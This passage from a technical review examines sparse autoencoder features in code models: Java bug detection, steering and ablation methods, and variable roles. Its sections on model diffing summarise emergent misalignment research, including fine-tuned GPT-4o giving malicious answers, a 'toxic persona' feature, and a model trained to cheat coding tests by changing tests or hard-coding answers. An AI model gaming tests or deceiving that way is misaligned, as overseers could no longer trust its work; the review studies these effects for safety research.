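Another remedy is to test features on held-out data. Tahimic and Cheng chose features on 50 percent of the problems, set thresholds and steering strengths on 10 percent, and tested on the remaining 40 percent. A feature chosen only because of luck should score about zero on new problems, on average. Even a feature that does track the concept will usually score lower than it did in the search, because luck contributed to its high score there. On the held-out problems, the two features with the highest t-statistics ranked solved and unsolved problems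 only slightly better than guessing, at about 0.6 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

Held-out data can't correct a biased comparison. If solved problems have shorter descriptions, a feature for short prompts will separate solved from unsolved problems in the new data as well. Researchers should therefore also compare the chosen feature with several random features from the same layer that are active about as often, because a single one can't show how much they vary. If many of them separate the two sets equally well, the chosen feature probably reflects some broad difference between the sets. In their steering experiments, Tahimic and Cheng used one control feature from layer 1, while the features under test came from layers 16 and 25.

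### Detecting bugs in Java

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, applied the reverse search to a practical task. They used three collections of Java functions, each with a buggy version and a patched version, which makes the pairs natural approximations of minimal pairs. They ran every function through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, encoded the activations at each layer with existing SAEs, and ranked the features by

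*score = average over pairs of |strength on the buggy version − strength on the patched version|*

The researchers then gave the strengths of the top features to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained the forest on 80 percent of the data and tested it on the rest, leaving the language model unchanged.

The ranking ignores the direction of each difference, so features that are sensitive to any edit can fill the top of the list. Suppose one feature rises by 4 in half of the pairs and falls by 4 in the other half, while another rises by 1 in every buggy version. The first scores 4 and the second scores 1, although only the second is consistently related to bugs.

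The study reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged functions that are buggy) and recall (the share of buggy functions that the classifier flags):

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

Since half of the functions are buggy, labeling every function "buggy" gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67.

| Collection | Bugs | Language model | Reported F1 |
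|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java: real bugs from 2023 | 90 | Gemma 2B | 0.89 |
| Defects4J: real bugs from 17 open-source projects | 488 | GPT-2 Small | 0.76 |
| HumanEval in Java: artificially inserted bugs | 162 | Gemma 2B | 0.67 |

The HumanEval result is no better than always answering "buggy". The best result, 0.89, comes from the smallest collection. Its test set is a fifth of 180 functions, or 36, so one wrong answer changes the accuracy by almost 3 points. A score this high is unlikely to be pure luck, but the test set is too small to rank methods that perform similarly. Melo and colleagues also tried many layers and numbers of features, but describe only a training set and a test set. If they chose the best combination by its test score, the 0.89 is partly a selection effect.

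The SAE classifiers generally did better than the baselines, which were simple classifiers based on word frequencies and three fine-tuned transformers (GraphCodeBERT and two versions of ModernBERT). However, the comparison didn't include a probe trained on the original activations, so it can't show whether the SAE helped. The information may have been just as easy to extract without it.

One of the paper's examples shows how a feature can look more specific than it is. A buggy function adds a slash to a database address even when no database name follows. A GPT-2 Small feature is most active around the places where the function joins pieces of the address. The patched function also joins pieces of text, so the feature may respond to string concatenation, where bugs occur, rather than to the bug itself. Melo and colleagues caution that their features may reflect superficial patterns, citing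 evidence that SAEs also find interpretable features in untrained models. They suggest testing whether features can distinguish types of bugs, such as buffer overflows and injection flaws.

Even a perfect detector would not show what happens when a model writes code, because here the random forest classifies the functions and the language model only processes existing ones. The detector reaches an F1 of 0.76 on Defects4J using GPT-2 Small, although that model can barely write Java.

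### Comparing a model before and after training

Instead of using labelled programs, researchers can compare the same model before and after further training and look for the features that changed, a method called *model diffing*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used it in the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to explain a surprising effect of training on bad code.

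Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Wang and colleagues reproduced it and found that fine-tuning on false advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance has the same effect.

They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the original base model and used the same SAE for all later versions. They then searched its features in three stages.

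1. They ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature, they averaged the strength over all tokens except the system message and calculated how much it rose after fine-tuning. They averaged this increase over nine fine-tuned models and kept the top 1,000 features.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
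3. For each of the 40, they tried a range of strengths and chose the highest one that left no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

Each feature's number is its place in the first ranking. The final list included none of the nine features whose activation rose most. The most effective feature was number 10, and the others ranked as low as 573. A large increase in activation was useful for making a shortlist, but steering was necessary to find the features that mattered.

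In ordinary text, feature 10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In conversations, it is most active on attempts to get around a model's restrictions, especially by asking it to play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. Adding feature 10 made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned.

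A further test suggests why training on bad answers strengthens this feature. Steering the original GPT-4o with feature 10 lowered its prediction loss on all the datasets of incorrect advice and raised it on almost all the datasets of correct advice. Strengthening the persona therefore makes bad answers more likely, which is what the training optimizes for. But the persona also affects other behaviour, so the model changes more broadly than the training data would suggest.

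The features a search finds also depend heavily on the prompts. The 44 prompts contain no coding tasks, so the ranking was unlikely to find a feature for insecure code itself. When Wang and colleagues ranked features on examples from the fine-tuning data instead, feature 10 fell to 58th place, and two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000. Someone looking for a programming concept would need to compare the models on code.

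Feature 10 also doesn't detect vulnerable code as such. Training GPT-4o on synthetic insecure code activated it strongly, but training on vulnerable functions that people had written for real projects did not. Among models that stayed mostly coherent after training on the human-written code, less than 1 percent of answers were misaligned.

The feature gave early warning of misalignment from synthetic data. When Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5 percent insecure examples. Misaligned answers appeared only at much higher proportions, and 75 percent was enough to cause mild misalignment. The feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, for example by changing the tests or hard-coding the answers. That version gave no misaligned answers to the 44 prompts, but became more deceptive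 in other evaluations.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour and could measure it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. Longer training might change a model so much that an SAE trained on the original no longer fits it.

### Replications and doubts

Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen reported similar features in open models later in 2025. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four models with a better control, comparing each model trained on harmful advice with a copy trained on good advice about the same subject. Changes caused by the subject should therefore largely cancel out. They took the 200 features that rose most in each subject and used the labels to pick about 30 candidates per model.

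| Model | Candidates steered | Candidates that caused misalignment | Highest share of misaligned answers from one feature | Highest share from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

The last column gives the highest rate for any of the three subjects. The paper's summary gives lower rates for Llama (23 percent) and Qwen (25 percent). Based on the higher rates in the table, a single feature had a stronger effect than fine-tuning only in the two Gemma models.

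As a control in three of the models, Vetter and colleagues steered 50 random features from the same pool of 200, choosing the best strength for each in the same way. On average, 0.2 percent or less of the resulting answers were misaligned, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the candidate features. The control features had also risen after harmful training, so a rise alone does not explain the effect. A feature's rank within the shortlist did not correlate with how well steering worked. Choosing features by label made the search efficient, but it could also miss relevant features with unremarkable labels.

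Subtracting a feature tests more directly whether a fine-tuned model relies on it. In Gemma 2 9B, subtracting one feature lowered the share of misaligned answers to about 1 percent in all three subjects. But subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment when added to Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 did not restore normal behaviour across subjects. The feature that causes the most misalignment when added is therefore not always the one the model learned to use during fine-tuning.

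There are also doubts about the measurements. Vetter and colleagues had a language model judge 30 answers to each of eight questions. They note that critics have called this standard test unrealistic and sensitive to its thresholds, though in another study that used it, the judge agreed with human annotators on more than 90 percent of answers.

Narrow training may itself lead the search to the wrong features. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such training changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. A feature could therefore become more active because it reflects the subject of the training data, without contributing to the behaviour. Averaging over nine models, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces this risk, as does using a control model trained on the same subject.

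In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) studied why training on unfamiliar facts makes models answer more questions incorrectly. They used a gradual series rather than a comparison of two models. For each of three language models, they prepared seven training sets in which the share of unfamiliar facts rose from 0 to 100 percent, and looked for features whose average strength rose or fell steadily along the series. They repeated the search on 1,000 random resamples of the evaluation questions and kept only features whose changes ranked among the 1,000 largest every time.

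They did not correct for the number of features tested, arguing that a chance trend would not survive all the resamples. This is only partly reassuring, because every resample used the same fine-tuned models, so a trend that arose by accident during training could appear in all of them. Their steering results are more convincing. In models trained only on unfamiliar facts, changing a single feature recovered some of the lost answers. A model trained on familiar facts also got between 72 and 87 percent of these recovered answers right.

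## Changing features while the model writes code

A feature that separates programs with a running sum from programs without one may have no effect on the code the model writes. Researchers test for an effect by changing the feature during generation and comparing the resulting programs. The conclusions they can draw depend on how they change the feature and by how much.

### Steering, clamping and removal

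Steering adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction *d* to the activation *x*. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, write this as

*x′ = x + α m d*

Here *d* has length 1, *m* is a scale such as the feature's highest recorded strength, and the researcher chooses α. With *m* = 20 and α = 0.5, every activation moves by 10 along *d*, even if the feature was already active.

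Clamping sets the feature's strength to a chosen value *c*. The researcher replaces the strength *f* with *c* in the SAE's reconstruction and adds the reconstruction error back. Everything else cancels, which leaves

*x′ = x + (c − f) d*

With *c* = 10, clamping moves an activation by 10 where the feature was inactive and by 2 where its strength was already 8. Researchers sometimes clamp a feature to a negative value, which the encoder never produces.

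Ablation is clamping to zero, so *x′ = x − f d*. A stronger version removes everything along the direction:

*x′ = x − (d · x) d*

Ablating a feature and removing its direction can give different results because the encoder computes *f* with its own row and threshold. Suppose *x* is (3, 4), *d* is (1, 0), and *f* is 2. Ablating the feature leaves (1, 4), while removing the direction leaves (0, 4). If absorption keeps the feature from activating on this token, *f* is 0 and ablating the feature does nothing, but removing the direction still changes *x*.

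Weight orthogonalization makes the removal permanent. For every matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream, the researcher computes

*W′ = W − d (dᵀ W)*

For any input *u*, the dot product of *d* with the new output *W′u* is *d · Wu − (d · d)(d · Wu)*, which is zero because *d · d* = 1. If a researcher edits the embedding and all the layers this way, the model can't write anything along *d* for any token of any prompt. The edit therefore removes a direction found by an SAE at layer 16 from every other layer too, where it may serve a different purpose.

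Reconstruction error can distort any of these comparisons. Suppose a model solves 30 percent of tasks normally, 24 percent when an SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations, and 23 percent when that reconstruction also lacks one feature. The feature accounts for 1 point, not 7. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this mistake by comparing the reconstruction without a feature to the full reconstruction:

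*effect = token scores without the feature − token scores with it*

### Sufficiency, necessity and damage

Adding a feature tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour. Suppose a user asks the model for the largest value in a list, and adding a running-sum feature makes the model write `total += v`. The feature was enough to produce an accumulator in that context at that strength. But if the feature never exceeds a strength of 12 in ordinary programs and the effect appears only at 60, the experiment is weak evidence of how the model normally writes accumulators.

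Removing a feature tests whether the model needs it. If the model can no longer write a running sum, it needed something that the ablation took away. If nothing changes, the model may have the same information elsewhere. The two tests can also pick out different features, as they did in Vetter and colleagues' experiments with harmful advice.

Adding a large vector to a model's activations can break its output, whatever the vector's direction. Most current models rescale each activation to a standard length before every attention and MLP step. If a researcher adds a vector of length 300 at right angles to an activation of length 100, the sum has length 316, and rescaling it to 100 shrinks the original content to 32 percent of its usual length. With an added vector of length 1,000, only 10 percent remains. The later layers then receive a much weaker signal about the variable names, the indentation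 and the task description. The effects of smaller edits can also accumulate, because each altered token becomes part of the input for the next one.

Programs are especially fragile because a single wrong token can break them. If an edit to the model's activations has a 1 percent chance of causing a fatal mistake at each token, a 60-token program has a 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent, chance of avoiding one. Even an edit in a random direction should break a larger share of working programs than it repairs of failing ones, because a program can fail in many ways but usually needs a specific repair. Such an edit will probably still repair a few programs by accident.

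These problems determine which controls an experiment needs.

| Possible explanation for the effect | Control | Expected result if the feature carries the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Any edit of this size would have the same effect | Add several random directions at the same layer, scaled to move the activation equally far | The random directions produce the concept less often |
| The removed direction carries an unusually large part of the activation | Remove other directions with a similar average of (*d · x*)² | The other removals do less harm to the concept |
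| The model can no longer write code or follow instructions | Test unrelated tasks, such as a prose question or a function that doesn't need the concept | Performance on these tasks hardly changes |

Hoang and colleagues' ablations in Gemma 2 2B show how informative matched controls can be. In one task, each prompt defined arbitrary rules that linked groups of trigger words to a label, and the model had to apply them. The researchers used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. It fell to 18.4 percent when they removed nine features that were active on nearly all prompts, keeping the reconstruction error. When they instead removed each of 20 other sets of nine features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, accuracy averaged 93.6 percent.

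A researcher also has to choose the strength of an edit without looking at the test results. Trying twenty strengths and reporting the best one exaggerates the effect, just as choosing the best of many features does. *CorrSteer* (2025) sets the strength from the feature's average activation, which avoids a search and keeps the edit closer to the normal range.

### The code features of Claude 3 Sonnet

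Anthropic had already tried clamping on code. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. For the features they examined closely, they tried to show that the associated concept is present when the feature is active and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Two features from the smallest SAE became well-known examples of programming concepts.

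The code-error feature was active on a Python variable misspelt as `rihgt` and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme. It was inactive on typos in English prose, so it wasn't a general misspelling detector. It also responded to division by zero and to function calls with invalid inputs.

Templeton and colleagues then clamped the feature to a large positive value, and the model responded to a correct program with an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value, the model responded to a faulty program with the output it would have produced without the fault. When they also added the prompt symbol that marks a new line in an interactive Python session, the model rewrote the code correctly. They warned that this last result depended on the details of the prompt.

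These effects suggest that "this program will fail" is a more precise name for the feature than "make a mistake", because raising it made the model report an error rather than write faulty code. Lowering it usually made the model act as if the fault were absent, which would be a poor way to improve a programming assistant because the fault would still be in the program.

The addition feature is better evidence of abstraction. It was active on the name of a function, such as `bar`, if the function added its inputs, but not if it multiplied them. It was also active if `bar` did no addition itself but called another function that did. Changing what the called function computed was a counterfactual edit, because the name `bar` stayed the same. When the researchers clamped the feature on code without any addition, the model answered as if it had been asked to add.

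These demonstrations show that both features can influence how the model interprets a program, but not how often this happens across several hundred programs or whether the model needs the features. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points to a difficulty with testing necessity. If "code error" fits only the feature's strongest activations, ablating the feature also removes weaker activations that contribute to other computations, so performance could drop for reasons unrelated to errors. After the ablation, information about errors could also remain in weak activations of other features or in the reconstruction error, since the researchers reported only that their SAEs explained at least 65 percent of the variance.

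The project's best-known demonstration also shows that strong steering can override a task. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes a public version of the chatbot, available for 24 hours, in which Anthropic boosted a Golden Gate Bridge feature for every word. The chatbot brought the bridge into its answers whatever the question was. This shows that the feature affects the output, but a programmer needs steering that changes one part of a program without breaking the rest.

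### Correct and incorrect code in Gemma 2

Tahimic and Cheng measured the effects of changing features in Gemma 2 2B, using its Gemma Scope SAEs and the MBPP benchmark, a set of short Python problems with tests. They selected four features, two to predict whether a solution would be correct or incorrect and two to steer the model towards correct or incorrect code.

The unmodified model solved 29.9 percent of the problems. The published percentages all fit a held-out set of 388 problems, which would mean the model solved 116 and failed to solve 272.

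**Predicting failure.** Tahimic and Cheng describe their predictor of incorrect code, feature 5,441 in layer 19, as reliable because it has an F1 of 0.821. But a program that labels every solution "incorrect" has a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1, which gives

*F1 = 2 × 0.701 × 1 / (0.701 + 1) = 0.824*

The feature therefore does slightly worse than always giving the same answer. F1 is a poor measure here because most solutions are wrong. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a ranking score that was about 0.6 in the feature search, doesn't depend on the share of wrong solutions.

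With an AUROC of 0.6, the feature would not be a useful alarm for programmers. If its strengths followed bell curves of equal width for right and wrong solutions, a threshold that caught half of the wrong ones would also flag about 36 percent of the right ones. About 76 percent of the flagged solutions would be wrong, compared with 70 percent of all solutions, so a reviewer would gain little from reading the flagged ones first.

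**Steering towards correct code.** Adding the "correct" feature repaired 4.04 percent of the wrong solutions and broke 14.66 percent of the right ones. Tahimic and Cheng report that the repair rate is statistically significant and acknowledge the trade-off. Because the model fails more often than it succeeds, the two rates apply to groups of different sizes:

*gain = 0.701 × 4.04 = 2.8 points*

*loss = 0.299 × 14.66 = 4.4 points*

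The intervention repaired 11 programs and broke 17, so steering on every task would lower the share of solved problems from 29.9 to about 28.4 percent.

Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the predictor expects an error. With the hypothetical threshold above, this would repair about five or six programs and break about six, assuming steering works equally well on flagged and unflagged tasks. A stricter threshold might produce a tiny net gain, but the predictor is too weak to make selective steering worthwhile.

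Using weight orthogonalization to remove the "correct" steering direction broke 83.6 percent of the solutions that had been right, compared with 19.0 percent for a control. Removing the "incorrect" direction repaired only 2.2 percent of the wrong solutions, fewer than the control did.

| Intervention | Wrong solutions repaired, of 272 | Right solutions broken, of 116 |
|---|---|---|
| Steer with the "correct" feature | 11 | 17 |
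| Remove the "correct" direction | – | 97 |
| Remove the "incorrect" direction | 6 | – |
| Remove a control direction | 15 | 22 |

In the last row, removing a direction that was not supposed to represent correctness repaired 15 programs, while steering by adding the "correct" feature repaired 11. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the two interventions disturb the model differently. Still, a correctness feature isn't needed to explain a repair rate of about 4 percent. A fairer test would add random features from the same layer at the same strength and count the repairs.

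The difference between 97 and 22 broken programs is much harder to attribute to chance. The model's working solutions clearly depended on something in the "correct" direction, but it is unclear whether that was a representation of correctness.

The altered outputs give reason to doubt that these features represent correctness. After the edit, working code degraded into comments or empty strings. Many comments were still relevant to the task, so the model had kept some information about the problem. But if the edit had removed only a concept of correctness, we would expect the model to write ordinary programs that run but give wrong answers. Since it wrote no program, it had lost something more basic, perhaps whatever makes it begin the code after reading the prompt. Tahimic and Cheng's conclusion that these features are "necessary for code generation" fits this evidence better than the name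 "correct" does.

This explanation is plausible because they selected the features by comparing activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. If the model sometimes failed because it began with a comment or stopped early, a feature that makes the model start a function could separate solved from unsolved problems without containing any information about whether the algorithm is right. *CorrSteer* instead correlates correctness with feature activations on the generated tokens, which could already contain a mistake.

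The control also does not rule out general damage to the model. It came from a much earlier layer than the steering features, so the directions may have carried very different amounts of the model's activity. If the average of (*d · x*)² is 100 for one direction and 4 for another, removing the first removes 25 times as much. Controls matched on this average would make the comparison much stronger.

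Further tests could distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher could ask the edited model for ordinary prose and for trivial functions, such as one that returns its input. If the model writes normal prose but fails at trivial functions, the direction matters for producing code in general. The researcher could also count how many outputs still run. If the direction represents correctness, editing it should change the pass rate among programs that run, and removing it should leave the model able to write plausible but faulty code.

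A direction for correctness should also raise the pass rate when added and lower it when subtracted. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* reports this pattern for directions found without an SAE, with gains of up to 15.6 percent and losses of up to 12.9 percent in two Qwen2.5-Coder models. The gains are stronger evidence than the losses, because almost any disturbance can make code worse.

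**Attention to the tests.** Tahimic and Cheng also examined attention and concluded that successful generation depends on attending to the test cases in the prompt rather than to the problem description. They recommend that programmers emphasise test examples. This advice is reasonable for MBPP, where the tests often contain the required function name and show the input format, so a model that ignores them can fail even if it has the right algorithm.

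But attention weights show where a layer takes information from, not how much that information affects the final program. Deleting the description from some prompts and the tests from others would measure their effects directly. The result might also differ for tasks with long specifications that contain requirements the examples don't illustrate.

**Transfer to the chat model.** Tahimic and Cheng repeated some of these tests on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, using the same features and strengths. This model solved 38.4 percent of the problems. The predictor's F1 was 0.772, and steering repaired 2.93 percent of the wrong solutions. They infer that instruction tuning reuses correctness mechanisms learned in pretraining.

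The evidence for this is weak. Because the chat model fails less often, always answering "incorrect" would give an F1 of 0.762, so most of the predictor's score again comes from the share of wrong solutions. The repair rate corresponds to 7 of 239 programs. These repairs may show that the direction still affects the chat model, but if steering repairs programs partly by disturbing them at random, it would do so in the chat model too. There is no repair rate for matched random features in the chat model to compare with.

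### When the name fits but the steering fails

A feature's label usually comes from the text that activates it, so the label may not describe the feature's effect on the model's output. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, to find out how closely interpretability and steering are related. They used three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity.

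For interpretability, they used detection scores. For steering, they sampled 100 described features per SAE and tried six strengths on general instructions. They chose the best strength on half of the instructions and scored the other half. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (*C*), for following the instruction (*I*) and for fluency (*F*), and they combined the ratings as

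*steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)*

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a nonsensical answer gets no credit for containing the feature's concept.

Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's τ between interpretability and steering was 0.298. This means that in about 65 percent of pairs of SAEs, the one with the more interpretable features also steered better, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

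The relationship was stronger in the sparsest SAEs. With about 50 active features per token, which is common in the open suites, τ was 0.54. With about 520, it was −0.22, though the uncertainty range included zero. These results compare whole SAEs, so they don't directly show whether the better-labelled of two features in the same dictionary will steer better.

Wang, Hu and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.52 percent over an earlier method that also selected features by their effect on the output. Among the SAEs' selected features, the relationship between interpretability and steering disappeared, with τ close to zero. Measuring a feature's effect before relying on its label therefore makes sense for steering. A change in confidence is not enough to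 show that a feature is useful, because amplifying it can make the model more certain of the wrong token.

One reason for the gap is that the same feature can affect the output differently in different prompts. Hoang and colleagues studied this by ablating features in Gemma 2 2B across many contexts. For each context, they recorded how the ablation changed the score of every possible next token, then compared the directions of these changes.

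Two terms borrowed from programming describe different kinds of features. A *value-like* feature carries fairly stable information, such as which country a city is in. A *pointer-like* feature helps with an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same pattern.

Many programming concepts are likely to be pointer-like. For example, a feature might help the model return to the variable holding a running maximum. After `if v >`, the right next token is ` best` in one program and ` largest` in another. If removing the feature lowers the score of the right name by 2, the changes in the scores of ` best` and ` largest` are (−2, 0) in the first program and (0, −2) in the second. The dot product of these changes is zero, although the feature serves the same purpose in both programs. By contrast, removing a feature that promotes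 ` return` in every program would give changes that point in the same direction.

Hoang and colleagues found that features with one consistent effect were very rare. They selected 239 pointer-like features across four tasks and three SAE designs, counting a feature again if it appeared in another task. Their method could not classify 159 of these. Of the other 80, 74 had diffuse effects, three had effects confined to a few directions, and three had effects mostly in one direction.

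The value-like features came from a task about the countries of cities. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 had effects in a single consistent direction. Between 14 and 36 percent, depending on the SAE, had effects that stayed within a small set of directions. Removing a "France" feature could, for example, raise the scores of other countries in one sentence and of a language in another. Many features remained unclassified, so these shares depend partly on how strict the tests were.

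A feature with diffuse effects can still be important. The nine features whose removal cut accuracy to 18.4 percent in the trigger-word task were pointer-like. A researcher who expected useful features to always promote the same token would have missed most of them.

Steering could still work despite the diffuse effects. It adds the same direction at a middle layer in every program, but later attention layers can respond by retrieving a different variable name in each. The experiments also measured the effect of removing a feature where it was already active, while steering often adds a feature where it was inactive. The experiments covered one layer of one small model, with at most 64 contexts per feature.

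For code, researchers can replace the general ratings of concept, instruction and fluency with more exact checks. They can inspect the program's structure for the concept, run its tests, and see whether it parses. Steering with a running-sum feature might make the model add an unused accumulator to a function that finds the maximum. The program could still pass its tests, so researchers would also have to check whether the accumulator affects the result.

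## A controlled study of the roles of variables

Tahimic and Cheng read features and also changed them, but "correct code" is a hard concept to look for because a program can be wrong in many ways. The role of a variable is much easier to define. Vasson and colleagues tested the same roles in three ways. They predicted a variable's role from activations, edited programs so that a variable lost its role, and changed features while a model wrote code.

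### What a role is

Sajaniemi's *Visualizing Roles of Variables to Novice Programmers* (2002) defined a variable's role by the sequence of values it takes and how those values depend on other variables. The role doesn't depend on what the program does with the values, so a counter has the same role whether it indexes an array or only appears in a debugging message. Sajaniemi classified the variables in 109 programs from three Pascal textbooks, and three roles (constants, steppers and most-recent holders) covered 84 percent of them. Vasson and colleagues use a later version of the list with eleven roles, which Sajaniemi's *An Introduction to the Roles of Variables* extends to data structures.

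Rewritten with an index, the earlier `scan` function contains four of the roles.

```python
i = 0
total = 0
best = values[0]
while i < len(values):
    v = values[i]
    total += v
    if v > best:
        best = v
    i += 1
```

For the list `[4, 9, 2]`, three of the variables change as follows.

| Variable | Start | After 4 | After 9 | After 2 | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Stepper: its values are predictable from the start |
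| `total` | 0 | 4 | 13 | 15 | Gatherer: it combines the effects of individual values |
| `best` | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 | Most-wanted holder: it keeps the best value so far |

The variable `v` is a most-recent holder because it contains only the latest item. Both `i` and `total` change through `+=`, but `i` grows by a fixed amount and `total` by an amount that comes from the data.

Some evidence suggests that programmers think in these terms without having learned them. In *Roles of Variables in Experts’ Programming Knowledge*, Sajaniemi and Navarro Prieto (2005) asked thirteen professional programmers who had never heard of roles to sort 30 variables from five C programs into groups of similar ones. Excluding one participant who sorted by naming style, the programmers' groups had an average similarity of 0.51 to a grouping by role, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity was 0.19 to a grouping by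 the form of the assignment and 0.11 to one by naming convention.

Roles can still be ambiguous. A variable that runs through the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the previous two, may look like a stepper to a mathematician who knows the sequence and like a gatherer to a beginner. Sajaniemi and Navarro Prieto accept both readings because they define roles as cognitive concepts rather than technical ones. They also cite an experiment where computer science teachers assigned roles with 85 percent accuracy after a short tutorial. Automatic labels therefore can't be expected to match every reader's judgement.

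### Labelling 126,926 files

Earlier work had labelled roles on a large scale only by defining them more narrowly. *A Study of Variable-Role-based Feature Enrichment in Neural Models of Code* (2023), which examined Java code, covered two roles and defined a stepper as a numeric variable of a `for` loop that changes by arithmetic. That definition excludes the `i` in the program above, which belongs to a `while` loop.

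Vasson and colleagues wrote rules for all eleven roles and applied them to public code from GitHub. Their tool, Joern, turns a source file into a graph of its syntax, its possible execution paths and the flow of data between statements. The rules then check every assignment to a variable. For a most-wanted holder, they require a comparison between a candidate and the current value, followed by a replacement that depends on the comparison. They exclude the variable if any other assignment doesn't fit. For a gatherer, each new value must combine the old one with something that depends on data. The method doesn't require running the program, so it works on isolated files that can't be compiled.

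The result covers 126,926 files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, though only 53 of the files are in Ruby. About 1.74 million of the 3.53 million variables received at least one role. Fixed values, which never change after they are set, make up 74 percent of the labels, while there are only 37,006 steppers, 4,794 gatherers and 1,499 most-wanted holders.

To check the automatic labels, a human annotator assigned roles to 660 variables without seeing those labels. The sample deliberately included variables whose names suggested a role that the rules had not assigned, such as a variable called `best` that was not labelled a most-wanted holder.

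| Role | Automatic labels that the annotator confirmed | Annotator's examples that the rules found |
|---|---|---|
| Stepper | 96% | 58% |
| Gatherer | 90% | 72% |
| Most-wanted holder | 90% | 100% |
| Most-recent holder | 67% | 47% |
| All eleven roles | 86% | 68% |

The rules are fairly reliable when they assign a role but much less so when they don't. They missed 16 of the annotator's 38 steppers. These misses affect all the later results because the study treats unlabelled variables as negative examples. A probe that correctly recognises a missed stepper is marked wrong. The misses can also inflate a probe's score, since the probe may learn the code patterns that the rules happen to cover rather than the role itself. The study had only one annotator, so it is unknown how often two people would agree.

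### Reading roles from activations

Vasson and colleagues paired each variable that had a given role with one that lacked it. The two variables were in the same programming language, declared in the same way and similar on the surface. The test set contained 4,238 pairs. They read activations from four layers of each of five models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B) and used each model's open SAEs.

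The study reports average precision, which is computed by ranking the test variables from highest score to lowest. For each variable that has the role, we take the share of variables from the top of the list through that one that have the role. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If the first, second and fourth variables have the role and no others do, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average precision is 0.92. Because half of the test variables have the role, a classifier that gives every variable the same score gets 0.5.

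Averaged over roles, models and layers, probes on the activations reached 0.90. The best single SAE feature for each role, chosen on separate data, reached 0.72. Probes did better than single features for every role in every model.

A probe that could combine 64 features closed most of that gap and did almost as well as a probe on the full reconstruction, which draws on the whole dictionary. The SAEs' features therefore contain information about roles, but it is spread over several of them, as one would expect from feature splitting.

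The most-wanted holder shows that high scores can be misleading. The probes reached 0.95 on this role, but a classifier that used no language model, only counts of short character strings in the code up to that point, reached 0.90. The best single feature reached 0.75. Code that keeps a maximum tends to contain strings like `max`, `best` or `if x >`, which are enough to identify most examples. Only the 0.05 by which the probes beat the classifier could reflect something that the character counts miss.

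### Taking the role away

Matched pairs still differ in many ways besides the variable's role, so Vasson and colleagues also tested counterfactual edits that removed the role. In one program, a variable `x` starts at `p` and grows by a constant `step` on each pass through a loop, which makes it a stepper. The edit changes the update as follows.

```python
x += step                    # original: stepper
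x += step * (1 + abs(dy))    # edited: gatherer
```

The program recalculates `dy` on each pass, so the later values of `x` are no longer predictable. The operator and the variable's name haven't changed, so a feature for `+=` couldn't distinguish the two versions. Other edits change the operator, for example from `total += result` to `total = result`.

The test used 1,698 edits. Language models reviewed whether each variable had the role before the edit and lost it after. In the final round, they accepted 330 of 333 cases. The reviewers could see what each edit was meant to do, and neither human judges nor test runs confirmed their verdicts, so the test may include some faulty edits.

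The main measure is again how often a classifier scores the original program above its edited version, and guessing would give 50 percent. The ranges in the table cover the five models' averages.

| What the classifier reads | AUROC on matched pairs | Original scored above its edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.906–0.913 | 81–88% |
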